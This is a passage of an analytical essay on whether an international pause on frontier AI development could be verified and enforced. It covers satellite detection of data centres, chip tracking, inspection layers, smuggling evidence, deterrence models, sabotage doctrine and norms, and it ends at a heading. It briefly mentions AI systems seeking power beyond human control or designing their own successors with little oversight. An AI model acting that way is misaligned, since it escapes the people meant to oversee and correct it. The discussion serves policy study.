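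Most finished chips go into very large buildings. In November 2026 the largest AI data centre was Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site, which had a capacity of about 1,037 megawatts (MW), according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2 had about 946 MW and OpenAI's Abilene site about 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so an agreement between those two countries would cover most of that computing power.

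Epoch AI, a research group, used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify sites that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and it traced 78% of the chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Epoch looked only for large sites and relied on public information, so governments could probably find more.

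Large data centres are easy to spot in satellite images because of their cooling equipment. One researcher's detection software found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed every smaller one. A 10 MW site can run the equivalent of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that most sites of this size are detectable if nobody conceals them, but they cannot rule out concealed sites with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They warn that the 10 MW limit comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

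### Locating chips and checking their use

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret buildings, partly because the chip supply chain is so narrow. The survey covers three tasks: locating chips, checking that known chips aren't running a large training job, and checking that safety tests examine the right model. Inspectors could start on the first task immediately by visiting declared sites, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Chips could also report their own locations, but this would probably require better protection against tampering.

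Checking what the chips do is harder. A data centre could keep a register of its jobs, and inspectors could rerun a small random sample to see whether the results match. If they rerun 1% of jobs, a data centre that has misreported 100 jobs has a 63% chance of being caught, and one that has misreported 300 has a 95% chance. Inspectors must also check that the register accounts for all of the chips' time. But the reruns need a computer that both countries trust not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

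They found that most verification methods would need years of research, although physical access could often take their place. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* similarly argues that on-site inspectors who question staff could make unapproved training very hard to conceal. Such inspections would not have to wait for new technology, but they would require the kind of access that Coe and Vaynman expect states to refuse.

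*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six "layers" of verification for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. In principle, a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself.

| Layer | What it checks | What is ready and what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records of what each chip has run | Some features exist, but insecure chips may need replacing |
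| Network taps | Whether data passing between chips matches the declared work | Taps and methods of analysis need development |
| Sensors such as power meters | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and trusted computers need development |
| Whistleblower programmes | Anything that staff know | Could start soon, but effectiveness is unclear |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Could start soon, but effectiveness is unclear |
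| National intelligence | Anything that agencies can collect | Already in use, but other countries can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around the first three layers until the technology improves. Much of the work needed to improve it remains to be done. IFP, an American think tank, has recommended building hardware testbeds and a fully verifiable data centre.

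Cost seems to be a smaller obstacle. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the site's price, and that taps on the much heavier traffic inside it would cost about 0.2% to 1.5%. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which inspectors would analyse the recorded traffic on computers with no outside connection, to protect both sides' secrets.

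*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report by Ben Harack and colleagues for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. It still concludes that countries could verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years if they installed purpose-built hardware. Its measures include inspections of data centres and chip factories, a register of chip locations, and monitoring devices on or beside the chips. Inspections and the register could begin while engineers developed the devices.

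### Plan A

Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China, combines many of these measures. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate existing ones and move them to data centres that each side could audit. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, says in his Astral Codex Ten essay *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the countries could find 98.5% of existing chips from sales records and the size of the sites. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, put the initial hardware cost in the single-digit billions of dollars, plus perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre.

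*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, gives a colleague's median estimate that a competent Chinese project could secretly divert about 0.5% of the world's compute, or about 100,000 of the world's 20.2 million chips. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centre in September 2024 had about 100,000 H100-equivalents. A project of that size would be far behind today's frontier, but it could train models as capable as those near the frontier two years ago, and better ones as algorithms improved.

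In *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project calls its modelling of secret projects a current best guess. No inspection has tested these estimates.

### The weakest check

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks, and a violation could occur in any of them. A well-informed violator would choose the one where detection was least likely, so a verification regime is about as strong as its weakest check.

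| Task | Chance of detecting a violation | After improving the strongest check | After improving the weakest check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that declared models and outputs are what the developer claims | 90% | 99% | 90% |
| Check that declared models, data and code meet the rules | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Check that known data centres do no undeclared work | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Check that there are no hidden data centres | 30% | 30% | 50% |
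| **Chance of catching a well-informed violator** | **30%** | **30%** | **50%** |

The average of the four original figures is 70%, but using it in a model of deterrence would greatly overstate the risk to a cheater. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden data centres to fail first as violations require less compute.

Using several of Baker and colleagues' layers for the same task can strengthen a weak check. If whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each had an independent 30% chance of revealing a hidden data centre, there would be a 66% chance that at least one of them did.

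### How evidence adds up over time

A secret project has to avoid notice every month. Suppose staff reports and chip sales records each have a 2% chance per month of exposing it, and satellites and intelligence agencies each have a 1% chance. If these chances are independent, the project has about a 6% chance of being exposed each month.

| Time available | One source at 2% a month | All four sources |
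|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6% | 17% |
| 6 months | 11% | 30% |
| 12 months | 22% | 52% |
| 24 months | 38% | 77% |

In Gan's example, these four sources would have a 52% chance of exposing a breakout within the 12-month response window at the start of a pause, but only a 29% chance within the 5.7-month window two years later, just below the 32% needed.

The monthly chances may not be independent, because analysts who mistake a data centre for a warehouse in one month's satellite images will probably do so the next month too. If half of all possible projects left no evidence that any source could recognise, the 12-month figure would fall to 26%, and the chance of detection would never exceed 50%, however long the projects ran. But evidence from one source can also make another more effective. A vague report from an employee might not prove anything, but an agency could use it to decide where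 to point a satellite.

False alarms also take up time. A 2023 estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of data centres above 10 MW at 335 to 1,325. A method that wrongly flagged 1% of them would produce 3 to 13 false alarms per search. Among the 10,000 to 30,000 sites above 0.1 MW, it would produce 100 to 300. Inspectors could visit a dozen sites quickly, but visiting 300 might take longer than the response window.

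### What chip smuggling shows

Export controls provide the best real-world evidence of how well governments can track chips, and it is discouraging. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's. That share of world compute is six times the share estimated for a secret Chinese project under Plan A.

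Public allegations of chip smuggling account for almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. To estimate the rest, Epoch AI assumed that 10% to 80% of smuggling is detected, with a central figure of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The study therefore doesn't measure the true detection rate.

Later evidence also points to large flows. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. C4ADS (2026), which investigates illicit trade, identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million and said this was almost certainly an undercount.

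Governments catch some smugglers, but not always quickly. In March 2026, American prosecutors announced the arrest of a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme (Fortune, 2026). Prosecutors say servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025, about ten months before the announcement. Officials had put some shipments on hold earlier, so they knew something before the public did. A ten-month delay would still fall within Gan's initial response window, but it would be too long a year into the pause.

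Defenders of an agreement can reply that export controls are a poor test of it. Washington imposed the controls without Beijing's help, and reselling the chips is legal inside China. Under Plan A, both governments would have auditors at the chip factories and could follow each chip to an approved site. This would make it much harder to acquire new chips secretly, but it wouldn't locate the chips that smugglers have already delivered. An amnesty might persuade many owners of those chips to declare them, though a government that was itself cheating would have little reason to help find the rest.

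### Better algorithms

Most proposals limit the number of calculations used to train a model, because inspectors can measure computing more easily than capability. But Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues acknowledge in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a capable model, so any fixed limit goes out of date. If the computing needed fell by two-thirds each year, a project that needed 100,000 chips today would need only 10,000 in about two years, which would put it at the edge of what satellites can reliably find.

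The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The next table shows how long a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would take to reach each limit, assuming that each H100-equivalent performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| Limit on training (operations) | Time to reach it |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 3 days |
| 10²⁵ | 1 month |
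| 10²⁶ | 9.5 months |
| 10²⁷ | 8 years |

A limit of 10²⁷ is much easier to verify, because a site small enough to avoid detection by satellite would need years to exceed it. But it would allow much more capable models. As algorithms improve, maintaining the same safety requires a lower limit, which is harder to enforce.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts regularly revise the limit, using tests of what models can do with a given amount of computing. This would keep the limit up to date but wouldn't make small projects easier to find. Controlling the chip supply would address that problem better, because inspectors can follow each new chip from the factory however low the limit is. If that control worked, a secret project would have to rely mainly on chips hidden before the agreement began. Countries could also restrict research to slow the improvement of algorithms. Even so, Alexander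 accepts that agreements between countries that don't trust each other will become impossible once ordinary academic hardware can train a dangerous model.

Even measuring computing perfectly wouldn't show that a model was safe. Baker and colleagues note that someone must separately establish whether a technical rule achieves its purpose. Scher and Thiergart point out that the science of testing models is still at an early stage, so inspectors might confirm that a model had passed every required test without knowing whether it was dangerous.

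### Research that looks like permitted work

Restricted research can also be hard to detect, because work on a better training method can look much like permitted work on safety or efficiency and may need too little computing to stand out. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes relying mainly on people. Governments would set up anonymous channels for whistleblowers, interview researchers and check financial records for suspicious hiring or chip rentals. Intelligence agencies would first identify people and organisations likely to do restricted research, as they have done when looking for secret weapons programmes. Leaders would also declare publicly that taking part was a serious offence, even under orders.

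These methods could find a project that satellites would miss, but nobody has measured how often they would. They also require surveillance that many scientists would resent, and some innocent researchers would come under suspicion.

Publishing research would help auditors tell permitted from forbidden work, but would also help secret projects. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that 38% of total AI progress would be available to secret projects if companies published all their training code and algorithms. Strict secrecy would cut this to 7%, but regulators and the public would then learn almost nothing about safety from the work. Plan A favours openness and would get more of its progress from additional chips at audited sites, because governments can guard chips more easily than ideas.

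Alexander reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that a secret project with the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. One co-author still puts the risk of a secret project overtaking the agreement, or being on course to do so, at around 20%. Another puts the chance that the agreement will break down or seriously weaken within ten years at about 50%. Both figures are personal judgements, but if they are roughly right, an open collapse is the larger danger, and better detection would do little to prevent a government from leaving the agreement.

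## The objection that the prize outweighs any penalty

A defender of the impossibility argument can include a penalty and still say that it makes no difference. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a country caught breaking a pause would suffer a finite loss, such as sanctions or military strikes. The value of winning the race to superintelligence is finite too, but "astronomically large". The author concludes that no rational country would pause, however dangerous it thought superintelligence was.

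The argument consists of four claims. The first is that winning ends the competition, so the threat of later punishment doesn't deter a country that expects to win. The second is that nobody can verify compliance. The third is that a country that can't estimate the odds should choose the option with the smallest possible regret, which is racing. The fourth is that uncertainty gives countries a reason to cheat in this case, although it is usually a reason for caution.

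### A prize that ends the game

According to the post, every proposal for a coordinated pause relies on the folk theorem, in which the fear of future losses keeps players cooperating. But the first country to pass a certain level of capability would gain a growing advantage, and its rivals would give up. The post adds that the folk theorem requires some chance that the game will go on forever.

That requirement is too strict. A game with a 10% chance of ending after each round is certain to end eventually, but patient players can still cooperate in it. In the earlier repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation required the next round to count at least half as much as the current one. With a 10% chance of ending, the next round can count up to 90% as much.

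A footnote makes a better point, which is that the game wouldn't end at random, because the cheat would choose to end it. A penalty that comes after the win is indeed useless. But a breakout takes time, and rivals can still impose a penalty during the response window. Suppose that winning is worth *V*, the pause is worth *S*, and a country caught in time ends up with a loss of *L*. If *q* is the chance of catching it in time, it has no reason to cheat when:

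*q* ≥ (*V* − *S*)/(*V* + *L*)

The table sets *S* at 100.

| Value of winning | Detection probability needed if the loss is 200 | Detection probability needed if the loss is 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 83% |
| 100,000 | 99.7% | 98% |

The strongest part of the objection is that a huge prize can outweigh every penalty governments could realistically impose, even though no finite prize outweighs every possible penalty. If a government really values winning at a thousand times the status quo, ordinary sanctions and imperfect inspection won't deter it.

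*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* (2025) went further and allowed the prize to be infinite, so that any chance of winning it outweighs any finite penalty. But a country that paused for ten years and then built superintelligence would also have a chance at the infinite prize, so the calculation can't show that racing now is better. The same author's later post calls the use of infinite payoffs a mistake.

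### Whether cheating leaves evidence

The case against verification rests on what the post calls "splice programs", research that looks exactly like ordinary AI development or safety work until it crosses the threshold. Secret nuclear programmes leak evidence that builds up over time, but the author thinks secret AI programmes leak almost none.

A clue should raise suspicion only to the extent that it is more likely if a country is cheating than if it is honest. Suppose inspectors think there is a 10% chance that a country is cheating, then find five independent clues, each twice as likely if the country is cheating as if it is honest. Their estimate should rise to 78%. If each clue is equally likely either way, their estimate should stay at 10%, however many clues they find.

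*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, the earlier essay cited to support this claim, is about a different problem. It argues that another year without an AI catastrophe is consistent both with one coming and with none coming, so the evidence can't settle the probability of doom. That is a good reason to distrust precise estimates. But a secret project already exists while inspectors are looking for it, and it needs chips, electricity and staff, which they could find. The claim is more convincing for a new training method that researchers develop inside a permitted project, since that might leave little unusual evidence.

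The post also sets too high a standard. It says that monitoring can't establish with "canonical confidence" whether a country is cheating. Canonical confidence means a probability that all reasonable ways of analysing the evidence would agree on. Deterrence doesn't need that much agreement. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of timely detection was enough.

A commenter suggested restricting advanced chip factories or giant data centres. The author agreed that these would be much easier to check than software, but replied that the dangerous threshold is a level of capability, and a breakthrough in methods could cross it without more chips. The reply is fair, but it suggests only that a pause based on chips would weaken as methods improved, not that such a pause could never begin.

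### The rule of smallest regret

The post argues that racing would be the right choice even if the game continued and compliance were verifiable. It relies on minimax regret, a rule for choosing without known probabilities. The regret of an option is how much worse it turns out than the best choice would have been, and the rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. According to the post, the largest regret from pausing is permanent subordination to a rival, while the largest regret from racing is being caught and facing a finite penalty, so the country should race.

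The author also calls pausing "robustly dominated", which would require racing to be at least as good as pausing in every case. But a country that races, gets caught and suffers military strikes may end up worse off than if it had paused, and one such case is enough to show that pausing isn't dominated.

Minimax regret could still favour racing, but the result depends on which losses the model includes. The post counts the penalty for being caught but leaves out the possibility, included in this example, that the country loses control of its own AI.

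| | Rival secretly races | Rival pauses, and racing would end in catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from pausing | −100 | 0 |
| Payoff from racing | 50 | −400 |
| Regret from pausing | 150 | 0 |
| Regret from racing | 0 | 400 |

The largest regret is 150 for pausing and 400 for racing, so pausing is the better choice under the rule. If the loss from the catastrophe were 100 instead of 400, the largest regret from racing would be 100, and racing would be the better choice.

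A defender could add a case in which the rival pauses and racing succeeds. If success were worth 1,000, a country that paused would have a regret of 1,000, and the rule would favor racing unless the loss from a catastrophe were larger, regardless of how likely either outcome was. The answer can therefore depend on which extreme outcomes an author includes. The post concedes in a footnote that its conclusion is contestable if the penalty for being caught is something like nuclear war.

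In its simplest form, minimax regret ignores probabilities, so better inspection makes no difference. The post uses a version that compares each option's largest expected regret across a range of probabilities. In the two-case example, the expected regret from pausing is 150 times the chance that the rival is cheating. With the milder catastrophe, the largest expected regret from racing is 100. If inspectors could establish that the chance of cheating is below two-thirds, the rule would switch to pausing.

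The author replies that the range never shrinks, because no evidence can distinguish a cheating country from an honest one. But this reply relies again on the claim that compliance cannot be verified, and the argument was supposed to work without that claim.

The claim that uncertainty favours cheating has a similar weakness. The author says that a country should pause only if it is confident that its rival's chance of cheating is very close to zero. But in the two-case example, pausing has the higher expected value whenever that chance is below about 73%, or below 40% if the catastrophe is the milder one.

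The author also describes a ratchet, in which each secret advance makes the next one easier. Cheating therefore becomes more tempting over time, and countries that foresee this should cheat now. The temptation also grows in Gan's model, yet the agreement there holds for almost 19 months. The ratchet is a good reason to keep a pause short or to strengthen monitoring as the pause goes on.

### If the winner loses control

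A commenter on *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* objected that AI systems might be the only winners, leaving humanity extinct or permanently powerless. A country that broke the pause would then lose along with everyone else. The commenter added that this danger should fall as people learn to manage it, so a pause would improve the chance that anyone wins.

The author replied that the prize's positive value is an assumption of the model, and that a possible catastrophe turns the prize into a lottery. Suppose winning with control is worth 1,000 and losing control costs 5,000. The lottery has a positive expected value only if the chance of losing control is below one in six. According to the author's essay on catastrophes, nobody can reliably estimate that kind of chance. If so, a government can't know that the prize is worth having, and uncertainty is as much a problem for racing as for pausing.

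The author also doubted that a pause would settle how dangerous AI is, because people would interpret the same events differently. If a new model found many serious security flaws, one observer might conclude that AI is escaping human control, while another might expect the discovery to prompt regulation that makes AI safer. A pause could still give engineers time to find better methods of control, even if people continued to disagree about the remaining danger.

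The author's main concern was that the countries most likely to break a pause would be the most reckless. This is a serious problem because fear of catastrophe wouldn't restrain them, but it is also a reason to add penalties or other obstacles that would.

The author tentatively suggests that American and Chinese companies develop AI together, so that no country reaches superintelligence alone. This would change the game's payoffs, and other policies could too.

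### Sabotage instead of punishment

Deterrence by denial can work even when the prize outweighs any penalty, because it lowers a rival's chance of winning. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a version of it in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They called it "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, each state threatens to sabotage any rival project that might give its owner control over everyone else. A state could begin by secretly disrupting training runs, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. MAIM requires no treaty or world government, because each state acts to protect itself.

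Suppose that winning is worth 10,000 to a country, an attempt costs 200, and the attempt has an 80% chance of success if nobody interferes.

| Response by rivals | Expected gain from an attempt | Chance that it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7,800 | 80% |
| A penalty of 1,000, certain but after the attempt | 6,800 | 80% |
| Sabotage that stops 95% of attempts that would have succeeded | 200 | 4% |
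| Sabotage that stops 99% of them | −120 | 0.8% |

Sabotage can deter an attempt without any punishment. It also gives some protection if deterrence fails. If sabotage stops 95% of attempts, the country still has a reason to try but will probably not succeed. If the prize were ten times larger, however, even sabotage that stopped 99% of attempts wouldn't deter the country.

A state also can't sabotage a project it hasn't found. If it finds only half of secret projects in time, even perfect sabotage leaves the country in this example with a 40% chance of winning. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that the strategy depends on rivals being able to monitor some level of AI progress and intervene early enough to prevent more advanced systems. MAIM therefore needs timely detection as much as a treaty does, and without a treaty it would have to rely mainly on spying.

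*The jackpot jinx* points out that sabotage may only delay a project. If a country could make one attempt a year, each with a 4% chance of success, it would have about a 34% chance of winning within ten years. The paper also notes that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas states may disagree about which AI projects are destabilising, and that some states are much better at cyberattacks than others.

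Delay may still be useful. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that sabotage couldn't permanently stop progress, because better chips and algorithms don't depend on a few large data centres. But they think it could give people more time to improve safety. They also warn that states might build AI systems to overpower their rivals, which could encourage those systems to seek power in ways that people can't control. They are unsure how the risk of losing control would change overall.

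Governments would also have to be willing to act. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the plan is unlikely to succeed. He and other critics have questioned whether powerful states have enough foresight to take aggressive measures against a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja replied in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that national security officials will understand the stakes. They added that even a state's allies would have good reason for alarm if it let AI design its own successors with little human oversight, because the result might be beyond any state's control.

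### The risk of war

Covert sabotage may become harder as developers improve their security, perhaps with the help of AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that even wars involving the leading cyber powers have produced few very damaging cyberattacks. If cyberattacks and other sabotage stopped working, states could threaten only military strikes. A government might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous model there, and the attack could lead to nuclear war.

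Suppose a strike is certain to stop a rival's project but has a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war, and that the war would be five times as bad as losing the race. The strike is worth the risk only if the rival would otherwise have more than a 50% chance of winning. A government that thought the rival was unlikely to win would hold back, and the rival might expect it to. Belief in a decisive prize therefore makes the threat to strike more credible and war more likely.

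In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use this connection to argue against racing. If superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage, a nuclear-armed rival has reason to attack before the leader acquires it. They think a race could avoid a serious risk of war only if the rival didn't understand the stakes, if the leader could keep its progress secret, or if the rival thought it could win the race. But a rival that doesn't understand the stakes gives the leader little reason to race. Secrecy is unlikely for such a large project. And a race close enough for both sides to expect to win would leave no time for safety.

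They identify two further dangers for the winner. A decisive lead probably requires very rapid progress, which makes AI harder to control. Even a controllable superintelligence would give a few people enormous power over their own country, which could end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the contest is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees at least an 11% chance that its rival will too, so Katzke and Futerman argue that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough.

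But their example treats being left behind as hardly worse than a mutual race, even though they assume states see being at a rival's mercy as one of the worst possible outcomes. If the payoff from being left behind were −20 instead of 0, a country would need to be at least 72% sure.

They also think an agreement is unlikely to need strong enforcement, because fear of war may be enough. They expect rivals to notice a secret project, since its data centres would be easy to observe. But this argument for restraint relies mostly on an unspoken threat of war for enforcement, and that threat deters a government only if it expects its rivals to carry it out.

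One of their examples supports the case for racing. Suppose American leaders think that building superintelligence has a 10% chance of ending in loss of control, but that China has a 20% chance of building it if the United States doesn't. If both outcomes would be equally bad for the United States, American leaders will build it despite the danger to humanity. An agreement that reduced China's chance to below 10% would reverse their decision, so here too the choice depends on how well an agreement works.

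### How decisive the advantage would be

The prize may also be smaller than the argument assumes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first country to build AGI would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate every other country. If AI improves steadily, a country with the best system might easily defeat one using today's AI but not one only slightly behind. A large lead is also hard to keep, because rivals can learn from a leader's models through ordinary access or steal them. When the paper came out, AI companies were generally thought to be at the second or third level of a five-level security scale, where the fifth is enough to stop the best-resourced state attackers.

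Military power also depends on the number of weapons a country can produce, and slow progress in robotics might limit that. An opponent with nuclear weapons would be harder still to dominate, because the winner would need to prevent almost any retaliation. *Demonstrating Restraint* says it is "not at all clear" that AI could make this possible.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that their doubts aren't conclusive. AI that improved itself very quickly might create a large lead before rivals could copy or sabotage it. They reply that such rapid progress would also increase the risk that no country stayed in control.

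They show how these points change the game by adjusting a prisoner's dilemma in two steps. The table gives one country's payoffs.

| | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original argument for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After adding the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After reducing the expected prize | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

They conclude from the last row that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. They are right that it is no longer strictly dominant, because racing gains nothing against a rival that holds back. But racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races, so a country with any doubt that its rival will hold back would race.

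Even a modest penalty for racing would change this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the numbers only to rank the outcomes, but if the numbers are treated as amounts, an expected penalty of 0.5 makes holding back the better choice for a country that is more than 50% sure its rival will also hold back. A penalty above 1 makes holding back better whatever the rival does. They do call for verification and enforcement. They say that enforcement would have to be very strong if AGI could bring a decisive advantage, and that few people have made concrete proposals for it.

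### How a leader might reassure its rivals

A leading country could also reduce the pressure to race or attack by making defeat less frightening to its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers how the United States might convince rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A country could make such a promise without pausing or slowing development, because the promise concerns how it would use AI.

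But an aggressive country would make the same promise. Suppose that avoiding an attack during development is worth 50 to a peaceful leader and 150 to an aggressive one, because the aggressive one also expects to gain 100 by dominating its rivals later. The aggressive leader would pay any amount that the peaceful one would pay to appear trustworthy, so spending money up front is weak evidence that a leader is peaceful.

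A penalty that the leader faces only if it breaks its promise works better, provided the penalty is large enough. Damage to its reputation probably isn't, since a dominant country might no longer care what others think of it. A leader that would gain 100 by breaking its promise would have no incentive to do so if it would forfeit something worth 120 held by a third party. The paper suggests that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another jurisdiction and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise.

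Such a deposit would have to be enormous if AI greatly increased the gains from domination, and an aggressive leader might take the chips back by force. Leaders' intentions can also change once they have overwhelming power. The paper therefore looks at ways to make an attack impossible, such as weapons that can fire only in response to aggression, or AI that refuses to help threaten another country's survival. Engineers don't yet know how to make AI refuse reliably, and rivals would struggle to check that no other system existed.

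Rivals may not need complete reassurance, because they don't know whether AI will bring a decisive advantage. Suppose a rival puts the chance that such an advantage is possible at 50%, the chance that the United States would get it at 40%, and the chance that Washington would then use it to destroy the rival's independence at 50%. The combined chance is 10%. If the rival would attack only when the combined chance exceeded 8%, reducing the last estimate to 30% would prevent the attack, because the combined chance would fall to 6%.

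To lower that estimate, the paper suggests putting officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty in charge of the relevant programmes. It also suggests requiring the president to consult Congress before any first strike, including a covert one. Both measures would be much easier to adopt than sending chips abroad, but a later government could reverse them.

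## Norms and restraint without policing

A norm can change whether a developer's leaders and staff want to go ahead, while fines, sanctions and sabotage change what happens to the developer if they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* defines norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden. Many people follow a norm only if they expect others to follow it too. According to *The interplay of social identity and norm psychology in the evolution of human groups*, someone who has internalized a norm treats it as a goal in itself, regardless of sanctions.

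### Where a norm enters the calculation

The earlier formula for breaking a rule on AI development used the detection probability *q*, the gain *G* and the loss after detection *F*. If the people who decide also think the act is wrong, they subtract a further cost, *g*:

(1 − *q*)*G* − *qF* − *g*

A company pays *F* only if it gets caught, but it bears *g* either way. If *G* and *F* are both 100, raising *g* from 0 to 30 lowers the detection probability needed for deterrence from 50% to 35%. With no chance of detection, *g* would have to be 100 to deter the company.

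A norm also reduces the number of actors willing to try. In the earlier example of 20 actors who each have a 10% chance of going ahead, a norm that dissuades 15 of them lowers the chance that anyone does from 88% to 41%. Finally, a norm makes insiders more likely to report a breach, which raises *q*.

A very large prize can overwhelm a norm, just as it can overwhelm a penalty. *Cooperation, social norm internalization, and hierarchical societies* models people who each give a weight between 0 and 1 to following the norm and the remaining weight to material gain. In a simplified version, keeping a deal brings a satisfaction of 4, and the material payoffs are those of the first prisoner's dilemma from earlier, where cheating a partner who keeps the deal pays 5 instead of 3. Anyone who gives the norm a weight above one third will then keep the deal whatever the partner does. If cheating paid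 1,000 instead of 5, the weight would have to be above 0.996.

Some people may refrain from something almost regardless of what they would gain from it. *The Rationale for Consuming Cognitive Enhancement Drugs in University Students and Teachers* found that a drug's usefulness had virtually no effect on willingness to take it among people who had strongly internalized a norm against such drugs. But those people were only stating what they would do, and better concentration is a small temptation compared with superintelligence.

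Governments also have much less control over *g* than over *F*. A parliament can raise a fine quickly, but people begin to internalize norms in early childhood and seldom change them later.

### Promises and punishment in the laboratory

Thomas Hobbes wrote that covenants without the sword are only words, and most impossibility arguments reflect the same view. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested the idea in *Covenants with and without a Sword*. Groups of eight people repeatedly divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource. The resource paid well until the group overused it. Self-interested players would put a total of 64 tokens into the shared resource, but the group would earn the most if they put in 36. The table shows average returns in this series of experiments when each player had 25 tokens and the temptation to overuse the resource was strong.

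| Rules | Share of the maximum return |
|---|---|
| No talking and no fines | −3% |
| Players can pay to fine one another | 39%, but fees and fines cancelled the gain |
| Players talk before every round | 62% |
| Players talk once and can then fine one another | 85%, or 69% after fees and fines |
| Players agree on their own fines | 93% |

Talking did more than fines alone, although nobody could enforce a promise and players learned only the group's total investment. Players broke their promises 13% of the time, compared with 5% in a version where each player had 10 tokens and less temptation to do so. Four of six groups chose to design their own penalties. They had the best results, and their members broke the agreement only 4% of the time. The other two groups earned 56% of the maximum. Since the groups made this choice themselves, the four may already have been more cooperative.

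Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, designed a game in which a selfish player would never punish anyone. They put 112 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens a round. Each token contributed to a common project returned 0.4 tokens to every group member, so keeping everything was the dominant strategy, even though the group received 1.6 tokens in total for each one contributed. In half the rounds, students could pay to reduce another member's earnings.

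| | Average contribution in the last round, without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| New group every round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Students gave up money to punish people they would almost certainly never meet again, apparently because free riding made them angry. This complicates the test of credibility for threats between governments, which depended only on whether a country would gain by carrying out its threat. Anger can make a threat believable even when carrying it out would be a net loss. However, governments may not behave like students, and each student in the punishment rounds knew exactly what the others had contributed, while no inspector could guarantee such exact knowledge of a rival's data centres.

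Contributions also fell as soon as the experimenters removed the option to punish. The threat of punishment had kept people cooperating, but at least over ten rounds, it had not led them to cooperate for its own sake.

### When a fine replaces a norm

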